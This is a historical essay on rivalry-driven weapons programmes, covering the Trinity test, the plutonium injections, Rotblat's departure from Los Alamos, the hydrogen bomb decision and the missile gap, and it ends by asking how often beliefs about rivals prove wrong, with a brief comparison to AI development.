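Germany had already surrendered when Los Alamos tested the first plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Groves chose the date because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. The laboratory had too few sound blocks of explosive for both the bomb and a trial version without plutonium. To meet that date, George Kistiakowsky, the head of the explosives division, spent most of a night drilling into faulty blocks with a dentist's drill and filling the holes with molten explosive.

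The planners took fallout seriously. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), by a historian at Los Alamos, describes a rehearsal in May in which scientists blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with dissolved reactor fuel to see where the radioactivity went. An estimated 98 per cent of the radioactive material rose into the sky, much more than they had predicted. About three weeks before the atomic test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose even on "the most extreme assumptions". The army still assembled 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles for a possible evacuation and prepared a false story about exploding gas shells to explain it.

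Two days before the test, the project's doctors agreed on an upper limit for radiation exposure of 75 roentgens over two weeks and a threshold for evacuation of 15 roentgens an hour. The safety plan advised project staff not to take more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. Carr notes that this is roughly what an American nuclear worker may now receive in a year.

Groves and Oppenheimer kept one important precaution despite the deadline. They had planned the explosion for 4 a.m., when few people would be awake to see it, but it was raining, and rain could bring concentrated fallout down on a small area. They waited until about 5.30, accepting that more people might see the flash, but Groves would not move the date. The meteorologist called the weather "possible but not ideal" in the last forecast, and the winds were still unpredictable.

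Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. The head of the monitoring team measured 15 near the village of Bingham. These readings were at or above the evacuation threshold, but he ordered no evacuation because he believed nobody lived in the areas with high readings. The planners had tried to map every household but had missed the Ratliffs, a couple who lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon. Two of the doctors found the family the next day and decided not to move them for the time being. Rain the night before had probably washed fallout into their drinking water.

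Louis Hempelmann, the project's radiation safety doctor, later estimated that the Ratliffs had received 49.4 roentgens in six weeks. That was below the project's limit but about ten times what a nuclear worker may now receive in a year. Decades later he said of the test that "we were just damn lucky."

In 2020 the National Cancer Institute published six papers on the Trinity test and concluded that the radiation doses and the number of resulting cancers were too uncertain for firm estimates. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fallout from the test had reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days.

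According to an account in the National Security Archive, Groves ignored what his chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, had found about the test's fallout. Two weeks after the test, Groves told the army's chief of staff that he expected no damaging effects "on the ground from radioactive materials" from a bomb dropped on Japan. He had some grounds for this, since a bomb that explodes high in the air, as the Hiroshima bomb did, draws up much less soil and leaves less local fallout. But his statement left out the danger of radioactive material in the air.

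Fear of Germany explains none of the risks on the day of the test. The war with Japan and the negotiations with Stalin determined the date, secrecy was the reason for the 4 a.m. start, and the project failed to find the Ratliffs through ignorance. Some of the carelessness continued when there was no deadline. In October 1945 scientists were taking their wives, and in some cases children, to see the radioactive crater, although Hempelmann recommended admitting only people with scientific work to do.

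### The plutonium injections

Hempelmann and Warren were also involved in experiments on hospital patients. Chemists at Los Alamos were handling growing amounts of plutonium, and some had swallowed or inhaled it. The doctors expected it to lodge in bone and perhaps cause cancer years later, as radium had done in women who painted luminous watch dials. They could measure the plutonium in a worker's urine but did not know how to estimate from that how much remained in the body, and animal tests could not settle the question because results differed too much between species. In March 1945 Hempelmann asked for tests on people, and Oppenheimer told Warren that he supported the request.

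President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments published the fullest account of the plutonium injections in 1995. Doctors injected 18 people between April 1945 and July 1947. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital at Oak Ridge after a car accident. The third, Albert Stevens, was thought to have terminal stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived until 1966. None of the patients could expect any medical benefit, and the committee found evidence of consent only for the last one. During the war even the word "plutonium" was secret, so doctors could not have explained the experiment properly without breaking security rules.

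The recorded reason for the injections was to protect workers, who did need protection, but the doctors exposed patients to a risk they had not agreed to take. The bomb project's schedule made this need urgent in spring 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. The schedule cannot explain the 15 injections, out of 18, that took place after Japan had surrendered. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about such experiments stay secret because they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

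## 1944 and 1945: Rotblat leaves and the project goes on

Rotblat joined the bomb project to deter Hitler, and he left at the end of 1944, once he believed that Hitler would have no bomb. Most of what historians know about his decision comes from a memoir he published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1985 and from his later interviews.

### A dinner with Groves and mornings with Bohr

In March 1944 Rotblat was living at Los Alamos with the family of James Chadwick, who led the British team there. Groves often came to dinner when he visited. Rotblat wrote in the memoir that on one of these evenings Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was "to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the Western Allies prepared their landing in France.

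He did not claim to remember the exact words. In his 1989 interview for the Nuclear Museum, he recalled Groves calling this one purpose of the project, a much weaker statement. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the remark believable but a little "too perfect". Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, provides some support for it by quoting John Lansdale, one of Groves's security officers, who wrote that Russia was "regarded, from an intelligence standpoint, as an enemy" from the beginning. Groves may well have said something like this without meaning that the government was paying for the bomb because of the Soviet Union.

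Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news. Sometimes he stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Until then Rotblat had thought only about Germany. He later traced his ideas about scientists' personal responsibility partly to these talks.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project as a step towards international control, and they wanted enquiries made into Bohr's activities. In their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they added that a finished bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They were already considering a target other than Germany two months before American investigators had firm evidence about the German project.

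### What the British knew

Historians disagree about how early Britain knew that Germany was not building a bomb. Military History Now claims that Churchill's government was sure for well over a year before it told the Americans at the very end of 1943. The evidence is mostly an absence of reports, since decoded German messages revealed rockets, new submarines and jet aircraft but nothing about atomic weapons.

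Britain may also have learned from Paul Rosbaud, a German science editor who spied for it, that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a 2008 conference paper, examines this claim and warns that the book that made it is thinly documented. In a note for the American Physical Society, the same author says there is good evidence that Rosbaud's report came in 1942, but that British intelligence still won't confirm it or disclose what it did with the information.

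British actions suggest that the government was less certain than this. In February 1943 it sent Norwegian commandos to sabotage the heavy water plant at Vemork in Norway. American bombers attacked the plant that November, at Groves's urging. In February 1944, after British intelligence learned that the Germans were moving the remaining heavy water, a Norwegian saboteur sank the ferry that carried it. By Houghton's count, 26 people drowned, all Norwegian civilians. A government that was certain there was no German bomb project would have had little reason to help with these attacks. Houghton describes a less certain government, which had watched German scientists and uranium supplies since 1940 but had never found the large industrial effort that a bomb would need.

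Some of the information available to the Americans also suggested that Germany was working on a bomb. In December 1943 Bohr told Robert Furman, Groves's intelligence aide, about his 1941 meeting with Heisenberg in Copenhagen. Bohr later wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If he told Furman the same thing, as Houghton thinks likely, the Americans heard about a German effort from a famous physicist just when the British were supposedly reassuring them.

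Rotblat saw a little of this intelligence himself. Chadwick told him that the Germans were putting up strange structures along the Channel coast, perhaps to fire radioactive shells at London, and asked him whether this was feasible. Rotblat calculated that they could not make nearly enough radioactive material. In October 1944 Chadwick, who had since moved to Washington, came back to Los Alamos and told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb.

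### The Alsos mission at Strasbourg

The Americans wanted direct evidence, so in late 1943 Groves set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany in search of laboratories, uranium and physicists. Its scientific head from May 1944 was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many German physicists personally. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him.

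The first finds were not reassuring. In Belgium in September 1944, the team learned that more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany since 1940. But when Boris Pash, the mission's commander, entered Strasbourg on 25 November, he found a large collection of papers belonging to the German physicists who worked there. Von Weizsäcker had fled. Another physicist, Rudolf Fleischmann, was hiding in a hospital in medical clothing and refused to say anything useful.

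Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and found his answer in the papers, many of them ordinary letters and gossip between colleagues. They showed that in August 1944 the Germans were still some way from a working reactor and had separated no useful quantity of the uranium needed for a bomb. He judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

This news immediately affected one military decision. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, asked Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, whether the army should speed up its attack and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb. Bush replied that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he had to. Fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason to hurry the army, but Los Alamos kept working at the same pace.

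Not everyone was convinced at once. On 18 December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. Furman had told him to kill Heisenberg if he concluded that Germany was close to a bomb, but nothing Berg heard suggested it was. In a letter of 13 March 1945, printed in Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), Gerard Kuiper, a member of Alsos, wrote that the Allies might still lose "if certain high explosives are developed in time". He worded this cautiously and was speaking for himself, not for the mission.

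Groves also remained cautious in writing. Three days after Kuiper's letter, he reported only that the Strasbourg evidence "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". In April the Americans found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), Groves then told the army's chief of staff that this seemed to rule out any German use of an atomic bomb in the war.

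Groves had probably made up his mind much earlier. His biographer, Stan Norris, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves was convinced by the beginning of December 1944 and then tried to limit who heard the news, so that the scientists would keep working. If Norris is right, the scientists were the last to hear news that would have tested their motives.

Alsos did not close either. In September 1944 Furman had written that he would shut down its atomic work as soon as it was clear that Germany had made no progress. A week after reaching Strasbourg, Goudsmit told his wife he might be home around Christmas. Instead the government gave the mission more staff and its own equipment. Houghton explains that its main task was now to keep German uranium, laboratories and physicists out of Soviet hands. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of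 Berlin, because it lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it before the Soviets.

### Rotblat's departure

When Rotblat asked to leave, Chadwick was unhappy and warned him that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans. Chadwick then spoke to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy. According to the file, Rotblat planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland to hand over the secrets of the bomb.

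The file had some basis. Rotblat had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he wrote that they discussed books, the war and his hopes of going back to Poland, but never the bomb. He believed that someone had overheard and distorted these conversations. Agents had followed him for months and invented conversations, but he could show that he had been elsewhere on the dates they gave.

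The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. On the way home, a box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Independent reports that he was also forbidden to contact his former colleagues and could not enter the United States until 1964.

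Because of the secrecy, Rotblat's colleagues heard only that he missed his family, so his departure could not influence anyone who stayed. Some people who later resigned from AI companies did explain their reasons in public.

### Why the others stayed

Once Rotblat had decided to leave, he could not ask his colleagues why they stayed, so he relied on conversations from before his decision and from long after the war. The most common reason he heard was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to put off that debate for longer because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a danger, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt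 their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority. Most of the scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

In his 2001 *Physics Today* article "The Early Days of Pugwash", Rotblat put more weight on inertia, saying that the scientists had come so far that they were eager to finish.

Robert Wilson, who headed a division of experimental physicists at Los Alamos, described something similar in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated. The idea had not been in the air, he said, and he and his colleagues had carried on as if programmed. This is closer to inertia than to curiosity or ambition, and it doesn't suggest that he lacked scruples. Wilson also recalled calling a meeting on what the bomb would do to civilisation.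 Oppenheimer argued there that the world had to know about the weapon before it set up the United Nations, or the next war would be fought with it, which is a moral reason for finishing the bomb that Rotblat did not list.

Many of those who stayed also knew less than Rotblat did. The historian Martin Sherwin told him in 1989 that Philip Morrison, another Los Alamos physicist, was still trying until quite late to work out from the movement of German supplies whether Germany had a bomb project. Someone who kept working in January 1945 may still have feared a German bomb. Nobody could have feared one after Germany surrendered on 8 May, so the period from then until August, when hardly anyone left either, is the better test of people's motives.

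Some of the project's scientists protested, mainly at its laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck sent a report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, and Szilard was another leading member. The Franck report asked the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. It proposed demonstrating the weapon first in a desert or on a barren island. Rotblat called it the first collective statement by scientists about the political and ethical consequences of their discovery.

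In July Szilard organised a petition to President Truman, signed by about 70 scientists in Chicago. The signers had feared that Germany might attack the United States with atomic bombs, and that the only defence would be to reply in kind. Germany's defeat had removed this danger, and with it the original argument for building the bomb. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Neither document changed the government's plans.

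These protests do not fit Rotblat's account very well, because the Chicago scientists raised the question of the bomb's use before the test and were not content to leave it to others. But the two documents were about what to do with the bomb, not whether to finish building it. The Chicago laboratory had also done much of its work by then, since the Hanford reactors it had helped design were already running. Its members had more time to think than the scientists at Los Alamos, and probably less to lose by objecting.

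In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Wellerstein argues that the American project's goals changed more than Szilard's views did after he helped to start it in 1939. Rotblat remembered a similar change in the project's goals.

### How far to trust the memoir

Rotblat published his account forty years later, and only because the editors of the Bulletin pressed him. His memory for dates was imperfect. He told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Norris found from Groves's appointment book that Rotblat was in Washington on 25 February, before he went to Los Alamos. Norris thinks the dinner probably took place at the end of March, when Groves spent several days at Los Alamos. Rotblat then stayed for another eight months, so the remark alone can hardly have made him leave. He told the writer in The New York Review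 of Books that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany.

The October date that Rotblat insisted on in 1989 is more plausible than that article's assumption that the news came from Strasbourg. Goudsmit did not begin reading the Strasbourg papers until 3 December, which would have left only three weeks for word to reach Los Alamos and for Rotblat to resign, refute the spying charges and travel to the coast. Chadwick more likely passed on an earlier intelligence report, perhaps a British one. The Digital Commonwealth catalogue entry for another interview gives a slightly different reason for Rotblat's departure: he asked to leave once he realised that the American bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. The memoir gives both reasons, and they are consistent.

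The more serious doubt is whether Rotblat left for moral reasons at all. He warned in the memoir that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", and that they were not necessarily unimportant. Wellerstein reports that Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, argued in a talk that the project had pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had let him in only as a favour to Chadwick. Groves became alarmed about foreigners when French scientists on the project began going home to see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. It then suited Chadwick to have only British citizens on the British team.

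This may explain why the authorities let him go, but it is a weaker explanation of why he asked. The trouble over the French reached a crisis in November and December, after the month when Rotblat said he had decided. He also remembered Chadwick trying to dissuade him. But Rotblat is the only witness to either point, and the official records can't settle the question because he and Chadwick had agreed to put a false reason in them. As he said in 1989, even that reason was partly true, because he had heard nothing from his wife for a long time and had always meant to return to Poland after the war. He could have wanted to go home and also believed that his work no longer had a purpose.

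Brown adds that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics in Britain for several years, including to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. His memoir describes a complete change of direction, to medical physics, and does not mention the teaching.

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds. Many accounts call him the only one who did, but the rule that kept him silent could have kept others silent too. Some physicists had refused to join. A reader commenting on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* names Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti.

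### A project without its rival

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the argument that an enemy might build the bomb first no longer applied. Houghton notes that American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it lacked uranium, industrial capacity and enough trained physicists, and had shown no sign of wanting a bomb. Ending the war quickly was a new argument for the bomb, and it did not depend on a rival. The Soviet Union was a possible future rival, but few of the scientists had joined the project to get ahead of an ally.

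Most of Rotblat's colleagues had joined because of Germany, so their fear was probably sincere. But staying required much less of them than joining. Rotblat had started work on such a weapon only after months of argument with himself and the start of a war, while his colleagues could continue simply by not leaving, and they always had a new reason to stay. Leaving also seemed pointless to anyone who thought about its effects, because one physicist's absence would not have stopped a project of that size. The premise that somebody will build it anyway was truest when the bomb was nearly finished.

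The rationale also lacked a stopping condition. Frisch and Peierls had argued that Britain should begin without waiting for proof of a German bomb, but nobody seems to have decided what evidence would be enough to end the work. Groves directed both the bomb project and American atomic intelligence, so the man in charge of the evidence also had the most reason to continue. Furman did set a stopping condition for Alsos, but his superiors kept the mission going after it was met. A stopping rule for the project would have needed someone outside to apply it, and people inside would have had to know the facts.

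Rotblat did not think his own conscience was a reliable safeguard. He ended the memoir by asking whether people had learned enough to avoid repeating their mistakes, and wrote that he was "not sure even about myself". He was not an absolute pacifist and could not promise to behave differently in a similar situation. *Rotblat leaving bomb project and not* (2009), an article on a Pugwash history site, says that people are often surprised to hear this from him. His first decision had rested on a fear that was reasonable in 1939, and another war could produce a similar one. He concluded that the priority was to prevent such a situation from arising, because once fighting starts, ideas of morality "seem to get thrown overboard".

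## 1949 to 1961: the Soviet Union as a real and an imagined rival

On 23 September 1949 Truman (1949) told Americans that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He said his government had always taken this possibility into account, but few officials had expected it so soon. Experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*. The United States now had a rival with an atomic bomb and had to decide whether to build a much larger weapon before that rival did.

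### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The larger weapon was the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which had interested Edward Teller since 1942. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years, not prevent it. After the Soviet test, Teller and several allies in Washington pressed for a crash programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work, asked its advisory committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion.

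On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years. Its builders could make it as powerful as they liked by adding cheap fuel, provided it could still be delivered. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build it. They still wanted other work on nuclear weapons, including atomic bombs for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more bomb material.

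Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a Super should never be built. They thought its dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They considered it uncertain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but their case did not depend on this. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a Super, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs.

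The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the Americans could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. They too relied on atomic bombs for retaliation.

The committee rejected the premise that things would be much worse if the rival had the weapon first. Its argument could therefore still hold if a Soviet programme were discovered, unlike a claim that the Soviets were not trying. It would fail only if a country with Supers could dominate one that had a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs.

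### The replies and Truman's decision

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought a country with Supers could do that. In a letter to Truman, he accused the scientists of contradicting themselves, asking why they objected to the Super in particular if it did no more than existing bombs. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might.

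McMahon himself reported the scientists' answer, which was that Moscow and Leningrad each covered little more than 100 square miles and atomic bombs could already destroy them. Once a country can do that, a bigger bomb may kill many more people without adding much deterrence. But McMahon also argued that having half a dozen Supers would free an attacker to use hundreds of atomic bombs against air and sea bases, and so destroy much of the force meant for retaliation. This was a better objection, though not an urgent one, because the Soviets had only just tested their first atomic bomb.

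McMahon also pointed out that Western intelligence had misjudged the date of that bomb by three years, so he thought it reckless to assume that a Soviet Super was a decade away. He wrote that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave similar reasons in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He thought a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might be "well along to completion". He had evidence that the Soviets were capable of such a project, but he cited none that one existed.

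Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, reported to Truman that three of the commission's five members opposed building the weapon at that time. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first and build the bomb if that failed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop a Super about as fast as the Americans. Henry Smyth, one of the three opposed, added that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

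Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the weapon would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review from that April, quoted a document that described the programme as directed towards "determining feasibility". But Truman had also ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb, as Foster, the acting secretary of defence, later noted in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

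Strauss had wanted to prevent a Soviet monopoly, but five months later officials were also considering the benefits of an American one. The National Security Council expected that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the risk of pressure or attack, and that an American lead would let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet Union for a time.

In this debate, those who appealed to the future of the human race mostly argued for restraint, as Compton had when he considered the danger of igniting the atmosphere. McMahon and Strauss appealed mainly to their own country's survival and strength.

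### What the Soviets were doing

Goncharov, a Soviet bomb designer, writes in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that spies' reports about American work on a Super began to reach Moscow in 1945 and prompted the first Soviet enquiries. In 1948 Klaus Fuchs, Peierls's former colleague, passed on more detailed documents. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a group under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, began to study the weapon that June. The group's official purpose was to check whether a Super was feasible.

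By the middle of 1949 the Soviet government had recommendations for a larger programme, but its leaders put off a decision until Truman's announcement. Four days after it, a committee in Moscow took up the matter, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets knew the principle, as Strauss had believed, but they were not close to finishing a bomb, which he had thought possible.

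The timing does not prove that Truman started the race. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb only the previous August, and might have gone on to the hydrogen bomb anyway. Sakharov thought so. According to the abstract of *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), he dismissed the idea that the United States and Moscow could have agreed not to develop it. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and his circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was not present when they made their decisions, but he knew the system from inside. In the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he recalled that he had felt like a soldier in a "scientific and technological war".

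Even so, holding back might have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did. But the Americans would have started a crash programme in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a large bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. York estimated that the Americans would have had their own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months' difference would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons.

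York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, since no American test would have shown them that a better design existed. He wrote before the Soviet archives opened, but Goncharov supports him on this point. Reports of the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 convinced the Soviet designers that an effective design existed, and they found the crucial idea in March and April. York still thought the chance that both countries would have avoided the weapon was much less than even. His view is compatible with Sakharov's, because the Soviets could have ignored American restraint without gaining much by doing so.

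How close the hydrogen bomb race was depends on whether the Soviet bomb of 1953 counts. Rotblat (2002) wrote in *Dr Strangelove vs St Sakharov* that "this time, the Soviets were not behind", but the 1953 bomb was less powerful than the largest American fission bomb, and the Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until three years after the Americans did.

By then Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build one too. At his security hearing in 1954 he also called the new design "technically sweet", which sounds more like the curiosity Rotblat had found among the scientists at Los Alamos. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer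 Case*, he said the committee's opposition had never been permanent, but then admitted that he had signed a statement saying the bomb should never be produced.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviets tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans soon believed there was a "missile gap", a dangerous Soviet lead in ICBMs.

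The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by former Senate intelligence staff member Greg Thielmann, gives the US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. In late 1957 the CIA predicted 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and the air force predicted 500. By early 1960 the CIA expected 36 by the end of that year, but the Soviets had deployed only two. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, a few months before the Soviets, and never had fewer than they did.

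In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. He told The Real News that the CIA thought that year that the Soviets had about 120 ICBMs, and the State Department thought about 160. In August he heard that the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, believed they had 1,000. In September, after new satellite photographs had covered the possible launch sites, Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four, compared with about forty on the American side.

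The official estimate that month was less exact, lowering the number from 140–200 to 10–25, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The analysts probably saw four in the photographs and allowed for others they might have missed. A later estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, confirmed that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM at only four launchers in one complex. The American Prospect (1994) adds that all four missiles were on low alert.

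Ellsberg and his colleagues had thought of the Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons. They expected the Soviets to build enough missiles to destroy the American bombers on the ground, and then to attack or blackmail the United States. The Soviets could have tried this only in the few years before the Americans had many missiles of their own, and they had let the chance pass. Ellsberg wrote that the new figure "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were bent on conquering the world as Hitler had been. It also invalidated nearly all the secret studies he had read and worked on for years.

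He may have inferred too much about Soviet aims. The first Soviet ICBM was large and clumsy, and the Soviet government may have been waiting for a better one. The later American estimate forecast 205 to 235 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1964, almost all for newer missiles. But a government planning an early surprise attack would be unlikely to wait, so the earlier figure was still evidence against the particular danger that RAND had been working to prevent.

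Ellsberg could not share the news with his colleagues at RAND, few of whom had clearance to know about the satellites. Officials who did know asked whether the planned American force was still large enough, and decided that it was. According to Ellsberg, nobody asked whether it was too large. He says the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought 400 missiles would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union but feared impeachment if he bought fewer than 1,000. One of President Kennedy's economic advisers saw the missile programme as a way to stimulate the economy. The United States went ahead with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As at Los Alamos after Germany dropped out, the work continued after the belief that had justified it was gone, this time partly for political and economic reasons.

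Some of the error came from confusing what the Soviets could do with what they probably would do. As Thielmann explains, the forecasts showed how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public compared these figures with the number the Americans planned to build. The Defence Department did not introduce an estimate of what was probable until January 1960. Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than what the Americans believed.

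The high estimates were useful to the air force, which wanted missiles, and to the Democrats, who wanted to win the 1960 election. Kennedy suggested on a tape described in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Eisenhower administration had also spread the idea of a missile gap. The army and navy had used the same data to estimate, correctly, that the Soviets had only "a few" missiles. Ellsberg's air force colleagues called that estimate treasonous and suspected the other services of protecting their own budgets, which may have been true.

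### How often rivalry beliefs are wrong

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2022 that the American races for the atomic bomb and the ICBM both rested on a mistake. In each case, well-meaning experts believed that a totalitarian enemy might get ahead. He thinks their main achievement was to hasten dangerous technologies, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the ICBM by around five years. He accepts that the scientists of 1939 were arguably right to act on what they knew, but warns that people working on AI could make a similar mistake.

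He describes two further mistakes, one American and one Soviet. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93. Moscow, for its part, assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for this reason it secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

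These cases show that intelligent people with access to secret information can be badly wrong about a rival. Belfield was looking for mistakes, so his cases do not show how often this happens. He acknowledges that some governments have judged their rivals correctly and others have underestimated them. The record is more mixed when the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet atomic bomb are included.

| Who held the belief | What they believed | What the rival was doing |
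|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, from 1939 | Germany might build an atomic bomb first | Reactor research, but no bomb programme |
| United States, before 1949 | The Soviets would have an atomic bomb around 1952 | Building one, which they tested in 1949 |
| Soviet Union, 1945 to 1950 | The Americans were working on a hydrogen bomb | Working on one, at low priority |
| Strauss, 1949 | The Soviets might have nearly finished a hydrogen bomb | Studying whether one was feasible |
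| United States, mid-1950s | The Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers | Building far fewer |
| United States, 1957 to 1961 | The Soviets would soon have hundreds of ICBMs | Deploying four by 1961 |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | The Americans would secretly keep germ weapons | They had ended their programme |

In nearly all of these cases the rival was working on something related. The believers were more often wrong about the work's size, progress and purpose than about whether it existed. People can easily mistake evidence that a competitor is trying for evidence that it could succeed first.

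Even with the Soviet atomic bomb, it is hard to say whether Americans judged their rival correctly. The bomb surprised the government, but York says that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. They needed four years and six weeks from the first American test. The germ-weapons case is hard to judge for a different reason. The Soviets were wrong about the American programme, but their mistake helped to create a real danger to the United States. An American who feared a secret Soviet programme in 1975 would have been right.

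Nobody seems to have made a fair tally. It would start with a list of cases drawn up without knowing how they turned out, such as every large weapons programme that a government justified by pointing to a rival. It would also cover the forecasts made at the time in each case, including those that officials ignored, and the threats that nobody noticed, which would be missing from a list of programmes because they prompted none.

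An error rate would also not settle what to do. Frisch and Peierls thought even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb was enough reason to begin, and a record of frequent false alarms would not refute them. That record would be a stronger argument against a costly or dangerous crash programme, particularly one that might provoke the rival into starting its own.

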